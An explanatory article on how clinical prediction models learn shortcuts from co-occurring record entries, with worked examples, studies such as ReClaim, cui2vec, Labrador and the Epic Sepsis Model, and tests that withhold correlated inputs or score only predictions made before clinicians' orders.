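# Co-occurrence shortcuts in clinical prediction models, and tests that withhold correlated inputs

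## Clinical records, prediction models and the meaning of a shortcut

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that uses a patient's medical record to date to estimate the chance of a later event, such as a first diagnosis of diabetes, a return to hospital or death. Researchers fit it to the records of past patients whose outcomes they already know. Certain entries in these records usually appear together, such as insulin with a diabetes code or antibiotics with an infection. A model can therefore score well by learning these patterns, while learning very little about what the entries mean for the patient's health. This shortcut works as long as the patterns hold, but it may fail for a patient whose record lacks one of the usual entries, or in a hospital with different practices. Researchers can test for it by withholding strongly correlated entries and measuring how well the model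 still predicts.

### What a record holds and who writes it

An *entity* is one kind of item in a clinical record, such as a diagnosis code, a drug, a laboratory test, a procedure or a symptom. Different people enter these items at different times. A doctor orders a blood test, and the laboratory returns a value some hours later. A nurse notes the temperature, a doctor writes free text about the visit, and somebody assigns diagnosis and procedure codes so that the hospital can send a bill. *The Role of Electronic Health Records in Advancing Genomic Medicine* traces the research use of these codes to billing, and in the United States to Medicare's demand for them in machine-readable form.

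An entry in a clinical record reflects both the patient's condition and the care the patient received. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) gives examples. The date on a diabetes code is the day a physician made the diagnosis, but the disease may have begun much earlier. A raised white blood cell count stays unknown until someone orders the test. The billing code for a visit may depend more on reimbursement rules than on why the patient came.

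They also measured how well the timing of laboratory tests predicted whether a patient was alive three years later, using data on 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 kinds of test. For each kind, they compared simple models that used the patient's age, sex and race plus either the test's result or its timing (the hour, the weekday and the gap since the previous test of the same kind). The result, the timing or both improved the prediction for 174 kinds of test, and the timing did better than the result for 118 of those. Patients with a normal white cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival of 85.4%, lower than that of patients with an abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%) count at 4 pm.

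The hour of a blood draw can predict survival without affecting it, because the hour is related to how sick the patient is. Doctors mostly see only sick patients in the middle of the night, and early-morning blood comes largely from people already in hospital. Adjusting for the clinical setting weakened the association but did not eliminate it. The models were deliberately simple, each using one test, and the advantage of timing might well shrink if diagnoses and drugs were added. Still, whether a test was ordered at all was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 22 of these, including the cholesterol tests typical of a routine check-up, patients with an order had better survival.

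The amount of data in a patient's record can also indicate how ill the patient is. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' health scale, who are severely ill, had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1.

### One prediction task from start to finish

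Current models work on such data at national scale. *Foundation Models to Unlock Real-World Evidence from Nationwide Medical Claims* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes ReClaim, a model with up to 1.7 billion parameters. It draws on insurance claims from more than 200 million people in the United States. After the researchers filtered the data and set test patients aside, about 118 million records remained for the main round of training.

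One of its tasks is to predict the first diagnosis of a disease, such as type 2 diabetes. For a patient whose record first shows the disease code at age *a*, the researchers choose a gap Δ, say one year, and set the cut-off at the last entry no later than *a* − Δ. For comparison, they take patients who never receive the code and give each a cut-off in the same ten-year age band as cases of the same sex. The model receives only the entries up to the cut-off and returns a score for the diabetes code.

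The cut-off guards against *leakage*, which occurs when the inputs include information that reveals the answer and would not be available when the prediction is needed. A diabetes prescription from the week after the diagnosis would be leakage, but a prescription for something else two years earlier would not.

Training adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions fit the training patients, and inputs that co-occur with the outcome can improve this fit. Researchers then need to test the model on patients who were not in the training data, whom they usually set aside by dividing the data at random. All of a patient's entries and images must stay on the same side of this split. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) gives the example of the chest X-ray model CheXNet, whose developers at first split their data by image,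 so that information about the same patient leaked from the training set into the test set.

The usual score is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

Here s₁ is the score of a patient with the outcome and s₀ is the score of a patient without it. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Ma and colleagues report a mean of 0.756 over 1,208 diseases with a gap of one year, so ReClaim orders about three pairs in four correctly. The mean is 0.81 with a gap of one month and 0.61 with a gap of five years.

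The score measures whether a *code* appears. When the task is to predict prediabetes, a patient who has the code for type 2 diabetes but not the one for prediabetes still counts as a healthy comparison. Ma and colleagues point this out themselves.

### Why a random split cannot expose a shortcut

Two entities *co-occur* when they appear in the same patient, visit or time window. A *correlated input* is an entity that co-occurs with the prediction target, or with another input, far more often than expected by chance. Suppose 80% of patients with entity A go on to have the outcome, compared with 10% of other patients. If researchers set aside a random fifth of the patients for testing, the percentages in that fifth will be close to 80% and 10%, whatever the reason for the correlation. A rule that relies on A will therefore do about as well on the test patients as it did in training, and its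 AUROC will not show whether A would predict the outcome elsewhere.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates shortcut learning with a toy example. A small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could therefore classify them by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three rules work well on test pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had relied on position.

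A *shortcut* is a rule that predicts well on data like the training data but fails when a correlation it depends on changes or is missing. Applying this definition requires a second dataset, real or constructed, in which the correlation is different. Someone must also decide which rule was intended, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that this depends on who is judging.

Correlations shape a model's *representation*, the list of numbers by which it encodes an entity or a patient. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents Delphi-2M, a model that uses 120 numbers for each diagnosis code. The team trained it on 402,799 participants of UK Biobank, a British research cohort, and kept the other 20% for validation. When the team mapped the codes, diseases from the same chapter of the international classification lay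 close together, although the model had no information about chapters and the grouping came purely from co-occurrence. Some of this grouping is medical knowledge, but the team also found that part of the map's structure followed the source of the entries, such as hospital data or self-reports.

### Three sources of co-occurrence

Shared biology is the least troubling source of co-occurrence. On the Delphi-2M map, the two types of diabetes are close to disorders of the retina and nerves because diabetes damages both. It is reasonable for a model to use this correlation to predict a higher risk of eye disease after a diabetes code, since diabetes causes the same damage in Copenhagen and Boston.

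Clinical routine also creates correlations between entries in a record. A doctor who diagnoses diabetes usually prescribes a drug to lower blood glucose, so the drug and the diagnosis code tend to appear together. If a patient changes hospitals and the new record lists the drug but not the diagnosis, a kidney disease model that uses the drug as a sign of diabetes will still correctly treat the patient as diabetic. Agniel and colleagues suggest that when a claims database lacks laboratory values, a short interval before a repeat test can similarly show which results were probably abnormal. Such inferences can become wrong when routines change. Some diabetes drugs, for example, are now also prescribed for weight loss to people who don't have diabetes.

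Other shortcuts depend on accidents of one hospital or dataset. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's rate of pneumonia. Even this correlation was real where it arose, because pneumonia was more common in some of those hospitals. A forecaster working only in them would be right to use it, but the token does not help predict pneumonia in a new hospital.

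Clinical datasets also combine records from different sources. Hospitals make 93% of the septicaemia diagnoses in the UK Biobank data, but the cohort lacks hospital records for some participants and periods. Shmatko and colleagues found that the septicaemia rate Delphi-2M predicts is eight times as high in people with any other hospital entry as in people without one. Part of this difference is presumably real, since people who have been in hospital are sicker, but part of it only reflects whose hospital data reached the cohort. The model cannot separate the two, and researchers disagree about how far such a correlated input is a legitimate clue.

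### Why models fail at new sites

A clinical prediction model that works where it was developed often works less well elsewhere. Lasko and colleagues call this *failure to transport*, and they count the same hospital at a later date as a different site. Their earliest example is a 1961 model of symptoms and disease that failed on outside data. They attribute every such failure to a difference between the joint distribution of the training data and that of the data on which people use the model. They name six causes, four of which researchers can control.

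| Cause of failure | Can researchers control it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Yes | The model relies on patterns that exist in the training set only by chance |
| Leakage | Yes | Staff number the patients source by source, and the source with most of the sick comes first, so a low number predicts disease |
| Different definitions | Yes | A sepsis model does worse where the evaluators define sepsis more carefully |
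| The wrong question | Yes | A model of deaths among pneumonia inpatients serves to decide who can go home |
| Different prevalence of causes | No | Diet, genes and exposures vary from place to place |
| Site-specific processes | No | Hospitals differ in which tests they order, when, and on what instruments |

The last row matters most for co-occurrence. A disease has causes C and effects E in the body. A model that had these could estimate the outcome Y from P(Y | C, E), which the site does not influence. But nobody records C and E directly. The record holds observations O, which depend on both the disease and local decisions about what to measure and when. A model of P(Y | O) therefore reflects the site's measurement habits as well as the disease, and a more powerful model can exploit those habits better.

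Lasko and colleagues doubt that deleting the unstable entries would help, because nearly everything in a record is unstable in this sense and the loss of information could be disastrous. They would rather split the model in two. One part, retrained at each site, would infer the state of the body from the local record, and the other would predict from that state and stay the same everywhere. In their best example, a referral model for eye scans had an error rate of 5.5% on the type of scanner it was trained on and 46% on another. Retraining only the first part lowered the error rate on the other scanner to 3%. The hidden state in that case was the layers of the retina, which experts could label. The hidden state behind diagnosis codes and prescriptions is harder to label, and they know of no experiment that measures how much each of the six causes contributes.

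ReClaim shows how hard the causes are to separate. On the same diseases, its mean AUROC was 0.028 lower in Stanford hospital records than in the claims data, and 0.059 lower at Yale New Haven Health. Ma and colleagues attribute the drops to higher disease prevalence among hospital patients and to differences in coding and timing. But prevalence was almost three times that of the claims data at Stanford and only one and a half times at Yale, where AUROC fell further. Prevalence is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, and the averages do not show which correlations no longer held.

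Withholding a chosen input isolates its effect better than testing at a new hospital, where many things change at once. One method, *removal at test time*, hides a correlated input in the test patients' records and leaves the trained model unchanged. The other, *removal in training*, withholds the correlated entity, or the records or links that contain it, before the model is trained. With either method, a lower score is hard to interpret on its own, because the input may have carried information that nothing else in the record could replace. A *reference model*, the same kind of model retrained without the removed input, shows how well the remaining inputs can predict the outcome. Suppose, with invented figures, that hiding a drug in the test patients' records lowers the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.70. If the reference model also reaches only 0.70, the drug carried information that the other entries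 could not replace. If it reaches 0.83, the other entries contained most of the needed information, and the original model had failed to use it.

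## How training rewards co-occurrence

During training, a model can often reduce its error fastest by relying on the entry that most commonly accompanies the target. Other informative entries then reduce the error only slightly further, so the model may barely learn to use them. This happens both in simple methods that count pairs of codes and in large neural networks that predict hidden parts of a record.

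### A disease, a drug and a finding

An invented example makes the effect easy to calculate. Of 10,000 patients, 1,000 have disease D. Doctors usually treat it with drug C, which appears in the records of 900 patients with D and 100 of the 9,000 patients without it. Finding M, a symptom that D often causes, is present in 700 patients with D and 900 of the others. C and M are independent given D, which means that among patients with the disease, those on the drug are no more likely than the rest to have the finding, and likewise among patients without the disease. These figures fix the whole table:

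| C in record | M in record | Patients with D | Patients without D | Share with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 630 | 10 | 98.4% |
| Yes | No | 270 | 90 | 75.0% |
| No | Yes | 70 | 890 | 7.3% |
| No | No | 30 | 8,010 | 0.4% |

*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) measures how strongly two entities co-occur. It is the logarithm of how much more often they appear together than they would if they were independent:

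PMI(x, y) = ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the share of patients who have both entities, and p(x) and p(y) are the shares who have x and y respectively. PMI is zero for independent entities and positive for those that co-occur more often than chance. For C and D the ratio is 0.09 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 9, so the PMI is ln 9 = 2.20. For M and D it is 0.07 / (0.16 × 0.1) = 4.375, and the PMI is 1.48. Neither C nor M affects the other, but they also co-occur four times as often as chance because both accompany D.

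The rule "C means D" is right for 98% of patients, and the rule "M means D" for 88%. C also has the higher AUROC, 0.94 against 0.80. But 100 patients with D have no C in their records, perhaps because nobody has treated them yet or because another hospital wrote the prescription. The rule based on C finds none of these patients, while the rule based on M finds 70.

A model can use both inputs. The best possible risk estimates, shown in the last column of the table, give a patient with M but not C a 7.3% risk, about twenty times that of a patient with neither. This helps a doctor decide whom to test. But 7.3% is far below 50%, so a yes-or-no prediction from both inputs would be identical to the rule "C means D", and learning about M would not improve accuracy.

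### From counts to code embeddings

The most direct way to build representations from co-occurrence is to compress a table of PMI values. Beam, Kompa and colleagues did this for 108,477 medical concepts in *Clinical Concept Embeddings Learned from Massive Sources of Multimodal Medical Data* (2018) and called the result cui2vec. Their data came from 20 million clinical notes, 1.7 million journal articles and the insurance claims of 60 million people. They translated the codes and terms into one vocabulary and counted how often each pair appeared together. Two concepts counted as co-occurring in the claims if a patient had both within 30 days, and in the articles if both appeared within a ten-word window.

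The table has a row and a column for every concept. Each cell holds a shifted positive PMI:

SPPMI(x, y) = max(PMI(x, y) − ln k, 0)

Subtracting ln k lowers every association value, and taking the maximum sets negative values to zero. In the invented example, k = 5 would reduce the value for C and D from 2.20 to 0.59 and the value for M and D to zero, so the table would no longer link the finding to the disease. Beam and colleagues used k = 1, which leaves positive values unchanged.

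They then applied a singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table by a product of smaller ones:

X ≈ U Σ Vᵀ

X is the SPPMI table, and the approximation keeps only the d largest components, with d = 500 in the final version of cui2vec. The embeddings are the rows of U√Σ + V√Σ, so each concept gets a vector of 500 numbers. Concepts with similar rows in the SPPMI table get similar vectors, so two concepts can be close together even if they never appear in the same record. For example, two alternative drugs for D would have similar vectors because they co-occur with mostly the same concepts, even though few patients take both.

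This construction also helps explain what some neural networks learn. Word2vec is a small network that learns word vectors by predicting which words appear near each other. In one common version, training contrasts each true neighbour with k randomly chosen words. Levy and Goldberg showed that this implicitly factorises a shifted PMI table without building it, a result that Beam and colleagues rely on.

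The resulting vectors capture many known medical relationships. Beam and colleagues tested them on pairs with a known relationship, such as premature birth and the lung disease bronchopulmonary dysplasia. They counted a pair as detected if its similarity exceeded that of 95% of random pairs of the same types, so chance alone would yield about 5%. Cui2vec detected 52% of known comorbidities, 46% of causal relationships and 57% of links between drugs and the conditions they treat or prevent. Vectors made by compressing the raw counts without the PMI step detected only 23%, 24% and 37%.

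A drug may treat a condition, cause it or merely tend to appear on the same bill, and each of these relationships shows up as a high similarity between their vectors. A user cannot tell from the similarity alone which relationship it reflects.

The method is still in use. In *Automated Hierarchical Graph Construction for Multi-source Electronic Health Records*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built SPPMI tables with 30-day windows for two American health systems with more than 15 million patients in total. They combined the resulting vectors with vectors that a language model produced from the codes' written descriptions, because codes with similar meanings do not always co-occur, especially across institutions.

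### Predicting hidden entries

Many larger models learn through *masked-code training*. Researchers replace some of the codes in a patient's record with a neutral marker. The model, usually a transformer, converts the visible codes into vectors and combines them, using weights called attention to set how much each position draws from the others. It then gives a probability to every code that might fill the gap. Its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the correct code. An algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of records. Nobody has to label the data, because the hidden codes serve as the correct answers.

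Suppose the hidden entry is D and the model only has to predict whether it was there. The mean loss depends on which inputs it uses:

| Inputs used | Mean loss in the invented example |
|---|---|
| None (10% for everyone) | 0.325 |
| M only | 0.239 |
| C only | 0.087 |
| C and M | 0.070 |

M lowers the loss by 0.086 when it is the only input. When the model already uses C, adding M lowers it by 0.017, a fifth as much. M contains the same information in both cases, but C already supplies most of what the model needs to predict D in these patients.

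Masked-code training can make this worse because the visible entries may include some that came after the hidden one, such as a prescription that followed a hidden diagnosis. Using those later entries in a real prediction task would be leakage.

The masked task can become easy when the data are laboratory tests. Bellamy, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer called Labrador on 100 million test results from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients at a Boston hospital. They grouped tests that a doctor had ordered for a patient at the same time, hid one test per group, and had the model predict which test it was and its value. On patients outside the training set, Labrador's perplexity for the test's identity was 1.02. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave a model equally uncertain, so Labrador almost always identified which of 529 kinds of test was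 missing.

Doctors order many tests in fixed panels, such as the complete blood count, and this probably explains much of the result. A model given every test in a panel but one can identify the missing test without having learned any physiology. A standard BERT model that Bellamy and colleagues trained for comparison also appeared to arrange tests partly by panel. On a map of its representations, the blood count tests merged into those of an extended version of the same panel.

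Success at the masked task carried over poorly to predictions about patients. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, narrowly beat Labrador at predicting cancer diagnosis, COVID-19 diagnosis and death from sepsis, while Labrador did best at estimating alcohol consumption. Masked training improved Labrador's results by 2% to 6% on three of the four tasks, compared with starting from random weights, but made them worse on cancer diagnosis. The BERT model did better on three of the four tasks when it started from random weights.

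Bellamy and colleagues doubt that trivial correlations are to blame, arguing that laboratory values are related in complex ways. They put more weight on the small amount of data and on how little laboratory tests reveal about a patient. But they also suggest that hiding only about 5% of the tests in each group may let a model succeed without learning much about patients. These explanations are compatible, because the name of a missing test may be trivial to predict even when its value is not. Labrador's estimates of hidden values were much rougher than its predictions of test names, with a typical error of about 11 percentile points.

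### Why the loss may not decide between two inputs

If two inputs always appear together, the loss does not depend on which one a model uses. Luo, Liu and Liu (2022), in *Deep Stable Representation Learning on Electronic Health Records*, illustrate the problem with diabetes, insulin and the eye disease that diabetes can cause. Suppose every diabetic patient in the training data takes insulin and nobody else does. One model could add 3 points to the risk of eye disease for diabetes, another could add 3 for insulin, and a third could add 1.5 for each. All three would make the same predictions in training and so have the same loss. Their predictions would differ for a diabetic patient whose insurance does not cover insulin and who takes a different drug.

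Luo and colleagues extend the argument to neural networks with imperfectly correlated inputs. Let E_D be the vector for a patient's past diagnoses, E_P the vector for past procedures, and f the network that predicts the next diagnoses from both. Because procedures follow from diagnoses, another network g can largely reconstruct one vector from the other:

E_D = g(E_P) + ε

The remainder ε is the part of the diagnoses that the procedures do not reveal. Substituting this into f gives

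f(E_D, E_P) = f(g(E_P) + ε, E_P)

The right-hand side contains only the procedures and the remainder. A deep network can compute g in its layers, so it can make the same prediction mainly from the procedures or mainly from the diagnoses. The smaller ε is, the harder it is to distinguish between the two using the training data.

To reduce this dependence, Luo and colleagues weighted the training examples to lower a statistical measure of dependence between the diagnosis and procedure vectors. They added the method to five existing models and tested it on MIMIC-IV and its predecessor, MIMIC-III. With a random split, it raised the average score by a relative 4.1%. When they trained on patients with Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, and tested on patients with private or other insurance, the gain was 10.1%.

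The larger gain across insurance types fits the paper's argument, but the gain on a random split is harder to explain, because the correlation is the same in training and testing and a model that exploits it should do well. Part of the benefit may come from less overfitting. The paper's measure compares the coordinates of one patient's two vectors and then averages over patients, so a low value does not show that diagnoses and procedures are independent across patients. The paper gives the feature contributions for a single patient as direct evidence that the models' reliance on procedures changed.

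### Why the simpler input usually wins

Real data usually include some patients who have one of two correlated inputs without the other. In the invented example there are plenty, and the loss does have a single best solution that uses both C and M. Training may still stop short of it. Consider a logistic model, which adds up a weight for each input:

ln [ p / (1 − p) ] = b + w_C C + w_M M

Here p is the predicted probability of D, b is a constant, and C and M equal 1 when the entry is present and 0 otherwise. Gradient training changes w_M in proportion to the average of (y − p)M, where y is 1 for patients with D and 0 for the rest. So w_M grows only while the model underestimates the risk of patients who have M.

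At the start, when the model predicts 10% for everyone, this average is 0.080 for C and 0.054 for M. Once the model has fitted C, it predicts 90% for patients who take the drug and 1.1% for the others, and the average for M falls to 0.011. Most patients who have both M and D also take C, so the model already predicts a high risk for them and w_M has little error left to correct.

With enough training, both weights approach their best values, about 6.7 for C and 3.0 for M. But researchers often stop training early or penalise large weights to avoid overfitting, and either practice can leave M with too little influence. Machine learning researchers call this effect *gradient starvation*.

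In neural networks, the form of an input matters as well as the strength of its correlation with the outcome. A drug code is a single entry that the network can use immediately. Other evidence for the same disease might be three laboratory values that are unusual only in combination, which the network would first have to learn to combine. By then, using the drug code may have removed most of the error. The tendency to learn simple rules first is called *simplicity bias*. Geirhos and colleagues' star-and-moon network, which relied on position instead of shape, is an example.

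Neither effect guarantees a shortcut, and the simplest rule is sometimes the right one.

### Do representations follow co-occurrence?

If models learn mainly from co-occurrence, their representations should reflect what codes mean less closely than they reflect which codes appear together. *KEEP* (Elhussein, Meddeb and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the similarity between embeddings of disease codes in UK Biobank correlated with co-occurrence in patients' records and with similarity in meaning. Similarity in meaning came from a medical ontology, a hierarchy in which type 2 diabetes, for example, is a kind of diabetes. Two diseases count as similar if their closest shared category is specific.

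| Embedding | Source of training | Correlation with ontology | Correlation with co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| cui2vec method | Patient records | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| GloVe | Patient records | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| node2vec | Ontology | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| KEEP | Ontology, then patient records | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| BioClinBERT | Medical text | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| BioGPT | Medical text | 0.48 | 0.25 |

The cui2vec method, which Elhussein and colleagues applied to the UK Biobank data, reflects co-occurrence more closely than meaning. GloVe, which fits its vectors to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts, reflects both about equally. Node2vec learns only from the ontology, yet its similarities correlate at 0.46 with co-occurrence in patients. Diseases that doctors classify together also tend to occur together, so an embedding that reflects co-occurrence has not necessarily learned a spurious pattern.

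KEEP itself starts from the node2vec vectors and adjusts them to the records while penalising large changes:

Loss = Σ f(X_ij)(w_i · v_j − ln X_ij)² + λ Σ |w_i − w_i⁰|²

X_ij is the number of patients with both codes i and j, and f is a weighting that keeps very common pairs from dominating. The vectors being learned are w_i and v_j, and w_i⁰ is the starting vector from the ontology. A larger λ keeps the result closer to the ontology, which matters most for rare codes, because they have few co-occurrences to learn from.

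In a comparison of eleven embeddings, KEEP had the best average rank across eight prediction tasks. Its clearest advantage was in predicting peripheral vascular disease among patients with type 2 diabetes, where its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.28, compared with 0.17 for cui2vec and 0.13 for GloVe. (This score is higher when a model finds more true cases with fewer false alarms, and chance would give 0.017.) For acute renal failure, KEEP scored 0.35, while cui2vec and GloVe both scored 0.36. Using the ontology evidently helps with some outcomes, but embeddings from co-occurrence alone are not always worse.

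The low correlations for the text models agree with a study of clinical notes by Noori, Mohanty and Manda (2025), *Semantic Analysis of SNOMED CT Concept Co-occurrences in Clinical Documentation using MIMIC-IV*. They examined concepts from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, and divided each pair's PMI by −ln p(x, y) to get a score from −1 to 1. They then compared these scores with similarities from language models that other researchers had trained, such as ClinicalBERT and BioBERT. With the same formula, the invented pair C and D would score 0.91, and M and D would score 0.56.

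Noori and colleagues found only a weak relationship between vector similarity and co-occurrence, and they give no coefficient. Many concepts with similar vectors rarely appeared in the same note, and most similarities fell between 0.7 and 0.9 regardless of PMI. A range this narrow makes a strong relationship hard to detect. The models they tested were also trained on text, and that training did not reward reproducing the co-occurrence of concepts in these particular notes. Models trained on the records themselves follow co-occurrence much more closely, as the UK Biobank figures show.

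### The same shortcut in cells

These correlations describe a model's representations after training and do not show how it fills in a hidden entry. More direct evidence comes from cell biology, where researchers train models on measurements of each gene's activity in individual cells. The method closely resembles masked-code training, with cells in place of patients and genes in place of codes. Many genes switch on and off together, so a model can often infer a hidden gene's activity from the visible genes.

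*Taking The Easy Way Out*, by Hacohen, Bingham and colleagues, reports that models reconstruct hidden genes from such partners and fail to learn features of the cell as a whole. The harm falls disproportionately on under-represented cell types, including rare and transitional cells relevant to disease, because they provide too little data to counteract what the model learns from common types. In the invented example, the 100 patients with D but not C are in a similar position, since they make up only 1% of the training data. The group's second abstract on this work, *Hiding in Plain Sight*, is more cautious, stating that a model "may" reconstruct genes in this way.

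In an independent evaluation, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) found a related weakness in two single-cell models, scGPT and Geneformer. Kendiukhov tested whether the models' attention weights help predict the effects of disturbing a gene. The weights did contain biological structure, including known protein interactions, but predictions from them reached an AUROC of only 0.70, no better than predictions from correlations between genes. Simple baselines that used properties of individual genes reached 0.81 to 0.88. Disabling the parts of the network that seemed to represent gene regulation did not make predictions worse.

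The comparison with clinical records is imperfect because genes that are active together often share a biological control, whereas codes may appear together only because of a hospital's routine. If anything, this gives a clinical model more non-biological correlations to exploit.

### Hiding correlated entries together

One remedy is to hide an entry together with the entries most closely associated with it. If training hides both C and D in the invented example, the model has to predict D from M, and using M again lowers the loss by 0.086 instead of 0.017. The model can still learn to use C in training examples where C stays visible.

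Hacohen and colleagues apply this idea in a method called CorrMask, which measures which genes vary together, links them in a graph and hides linked genes together. They report that it was substantially better at identifying under-represented cell types and better at predicting which genes are sensitive to a change in the number of copies. CorrMask also matched standard methods with as little as a third of the training data.

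A fair comparison must keep the amount of hidden data the same, because hiding more entries makes the task harder whichever entries they are. *Correlation-Guided Flow Matching with Annealed Masking for Spatial Transcriptomics Generation* (2026) describes one way to do this, as an exploratory extension of a model of gene activity in tissue. The procedure hides randomly chosen seed genes and their immediate neighbours in a graph of related genes. It sets the number of seeds so that the expected number of hidden genes matches that of ordinary random masking.

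Tests that a doctor orders together have no natural sequence, so if two tests in the same group are hidden, Labrador cannot tell them apart and would make the same prediction for both. Bellamy and colleagues concluded that hiding more tests might be impossible for this reason.

*DT-BEHRT* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the difficulty by predicting all the hidden codes at once from a single vector that represents the patient. Codes that repeat from visit to visit are a particularly easy clue, because a model can predict a hidden diabetes code in March by copying the one from January. The method therefore selects codes at random and hides every occurrence of each one in the record.

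Adding this training to the plain version of the model raised the AUROC for death in hospital from 0.892 to 0.914 in MIMIC-III and from 0.938 to 0.951 in MIMIC-IV. The gains for readmission were smaller, from 0.794 to 0.799 in MIMIC-III and from 0.702 to 0.709 in MIMIC-IV. The plain version had no masked training, so some or all of the improvement could have come from ordinary masking. Isolating the effect of hiding the repeats would require a comparison with a model trained with the same number of randomly hidden entries.

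The method also selects each code to hide independently of the others. When it hides every diabetes code in a record, it usually leaves the insulin prescriptions visible, and the model can predict diabetes from those.

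## When the record already contains the clinician's answer

A model can infer a hidden diabetes code from insulin prescriptions because a doctor has already diagnosed the diabetes and prescribed treatment. Many other entries in a clinical record also reflect a doctor's judgment. Doctors order a blood culture when they suspect an infection, start antibiotics when they think one is likely, and call the palliative care team when they expect a patient to die. A model that learns these correlations can score very well, and its predictions may well be correct, but they often come too late to help because the doctor has already reached the same conclusion.

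### From suspicion to alert

The best-studied example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment lowers the risk of death, so hospitals want a warning as soon as possible. This invented afternoon shows how an alert can look early and still be late:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | A nurse records a fever and a fast pulse |
| 14:10 | A doctor suspects sepsis |
| 14:15 | The doctor orders a blood culture and a lactate test |
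| 14:40 | The model recalculates its score with the new orders among its inputs, and the score triggers an alert |
| 15:10 | The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis |

An evaluation that compares the alert with the formal criteria would count this as a correct prediction made 30 minutes ahead, although the alert came 25 minutes after the doctor's orders. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, split the lead time into two parts:

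t_E − t_A = (t_R − t_A) + (t_E − t_R)

Here t_E is the time of the event, t_A is the time of the alert, and t_R is the time of the first recorded sign that a clinician had recognised the problem. In the example, 30 = −25 + 55, so the model's apparent lead comes entirely from the 55 minutes between the doctor's orders and the formal criteria.

The paper is a viewpoint with no new patient data, but it gives a simple proof that a high AUROC does not rule this out. If doctors placed an order for exactly the patients who would later have the disease, a model that only copied the order would have an AUROC of 1. All its alerts would come before the disease event but after the doctor's decision.

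Yang and colleagues argue that this problem can exist without ordinary leakage in time. At 14:40 the order was in the record with a correct timestamp, so a check for inputs from the future would find nothing wrong. But the hospital wanted a warning before 14:10, when there was no order for the model to use. Other researchers call this leakage, but the disagreement is mostly about the word, since whether the order was "available when the prediction is needed" depends on when the hospital needs the prediction.

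How much an order reveals depends on the doctors' judgment and on how they act on it. Let b₁ and b₀ be the probabilities that a doctor suspects the disease in patients with and without it, and let q₁ and q₀ be the probabilities of an order with and without suspicion. If the order depends on the disease only through the doctor's suspicion, then

P(order | disease) − P(order | no disease) = (q₁ − q₀)(b₁ − b₀)

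Suppose, again with invented figures, that doctors suspect sepsis in 80% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. They order a culture for 90% of the patients they suspect and 20% of the rest. Then 76% of patients with sepsis and 27% of the others have the order, a difference of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If a hospital orders cultures for everyone with a fever, whatever the doctor thinks, q₁ and q₀ are nearly equal and the order is weak evidence of the doctor's opinion.

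This makes the model's accuracy depend on how accurate the clinicians are. Yang and colleagues give an example with two groups of doctors, one whose suspicions are right 90% of the time and one whose suspicions are right 60% of the time. A model trained on equal numbers of patients from both groups learns to predict a 75% risk when the order is present and 25% when it is absent. Its yes-or-no predictions are right for 90% of the first group's patients and 60% of the second's. For the second group, its mean squared error is 0.2625, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% for everybody.

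Real records contain plenty of this information. As early as 2018, Agniel and colleagues found that the timing of a laboratory test often predicts survival better than its result. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues of about 42.9 million hospital stays. Models in that study used only administrative data and records of what the care team did, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, but performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record.

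### Scoring only the earlier predictions

To test for this shortcut through *removal by time*, researchers leave the trained model unchanged and score only the predictions it made before the clinicians' first recorded response. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, applied this test to the Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used sepsis models in American hospitals. Epic Systems, a supplier of medical record software, built the model as a logistic regression that includes antibiotics among its inputs and produces a score from 0 to 100.

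The study covered 77,582 adult hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. Kamran and colleagues treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as signs that clinicians were already responding. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The study used each stay's highest score before the cut-off, because an alert fires the first time the score reaches the threshold.

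| Predictions counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Before the order for fluids | 0.61 |
| Before the first order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 |
| Before the order for a blood culture | 0.53 |
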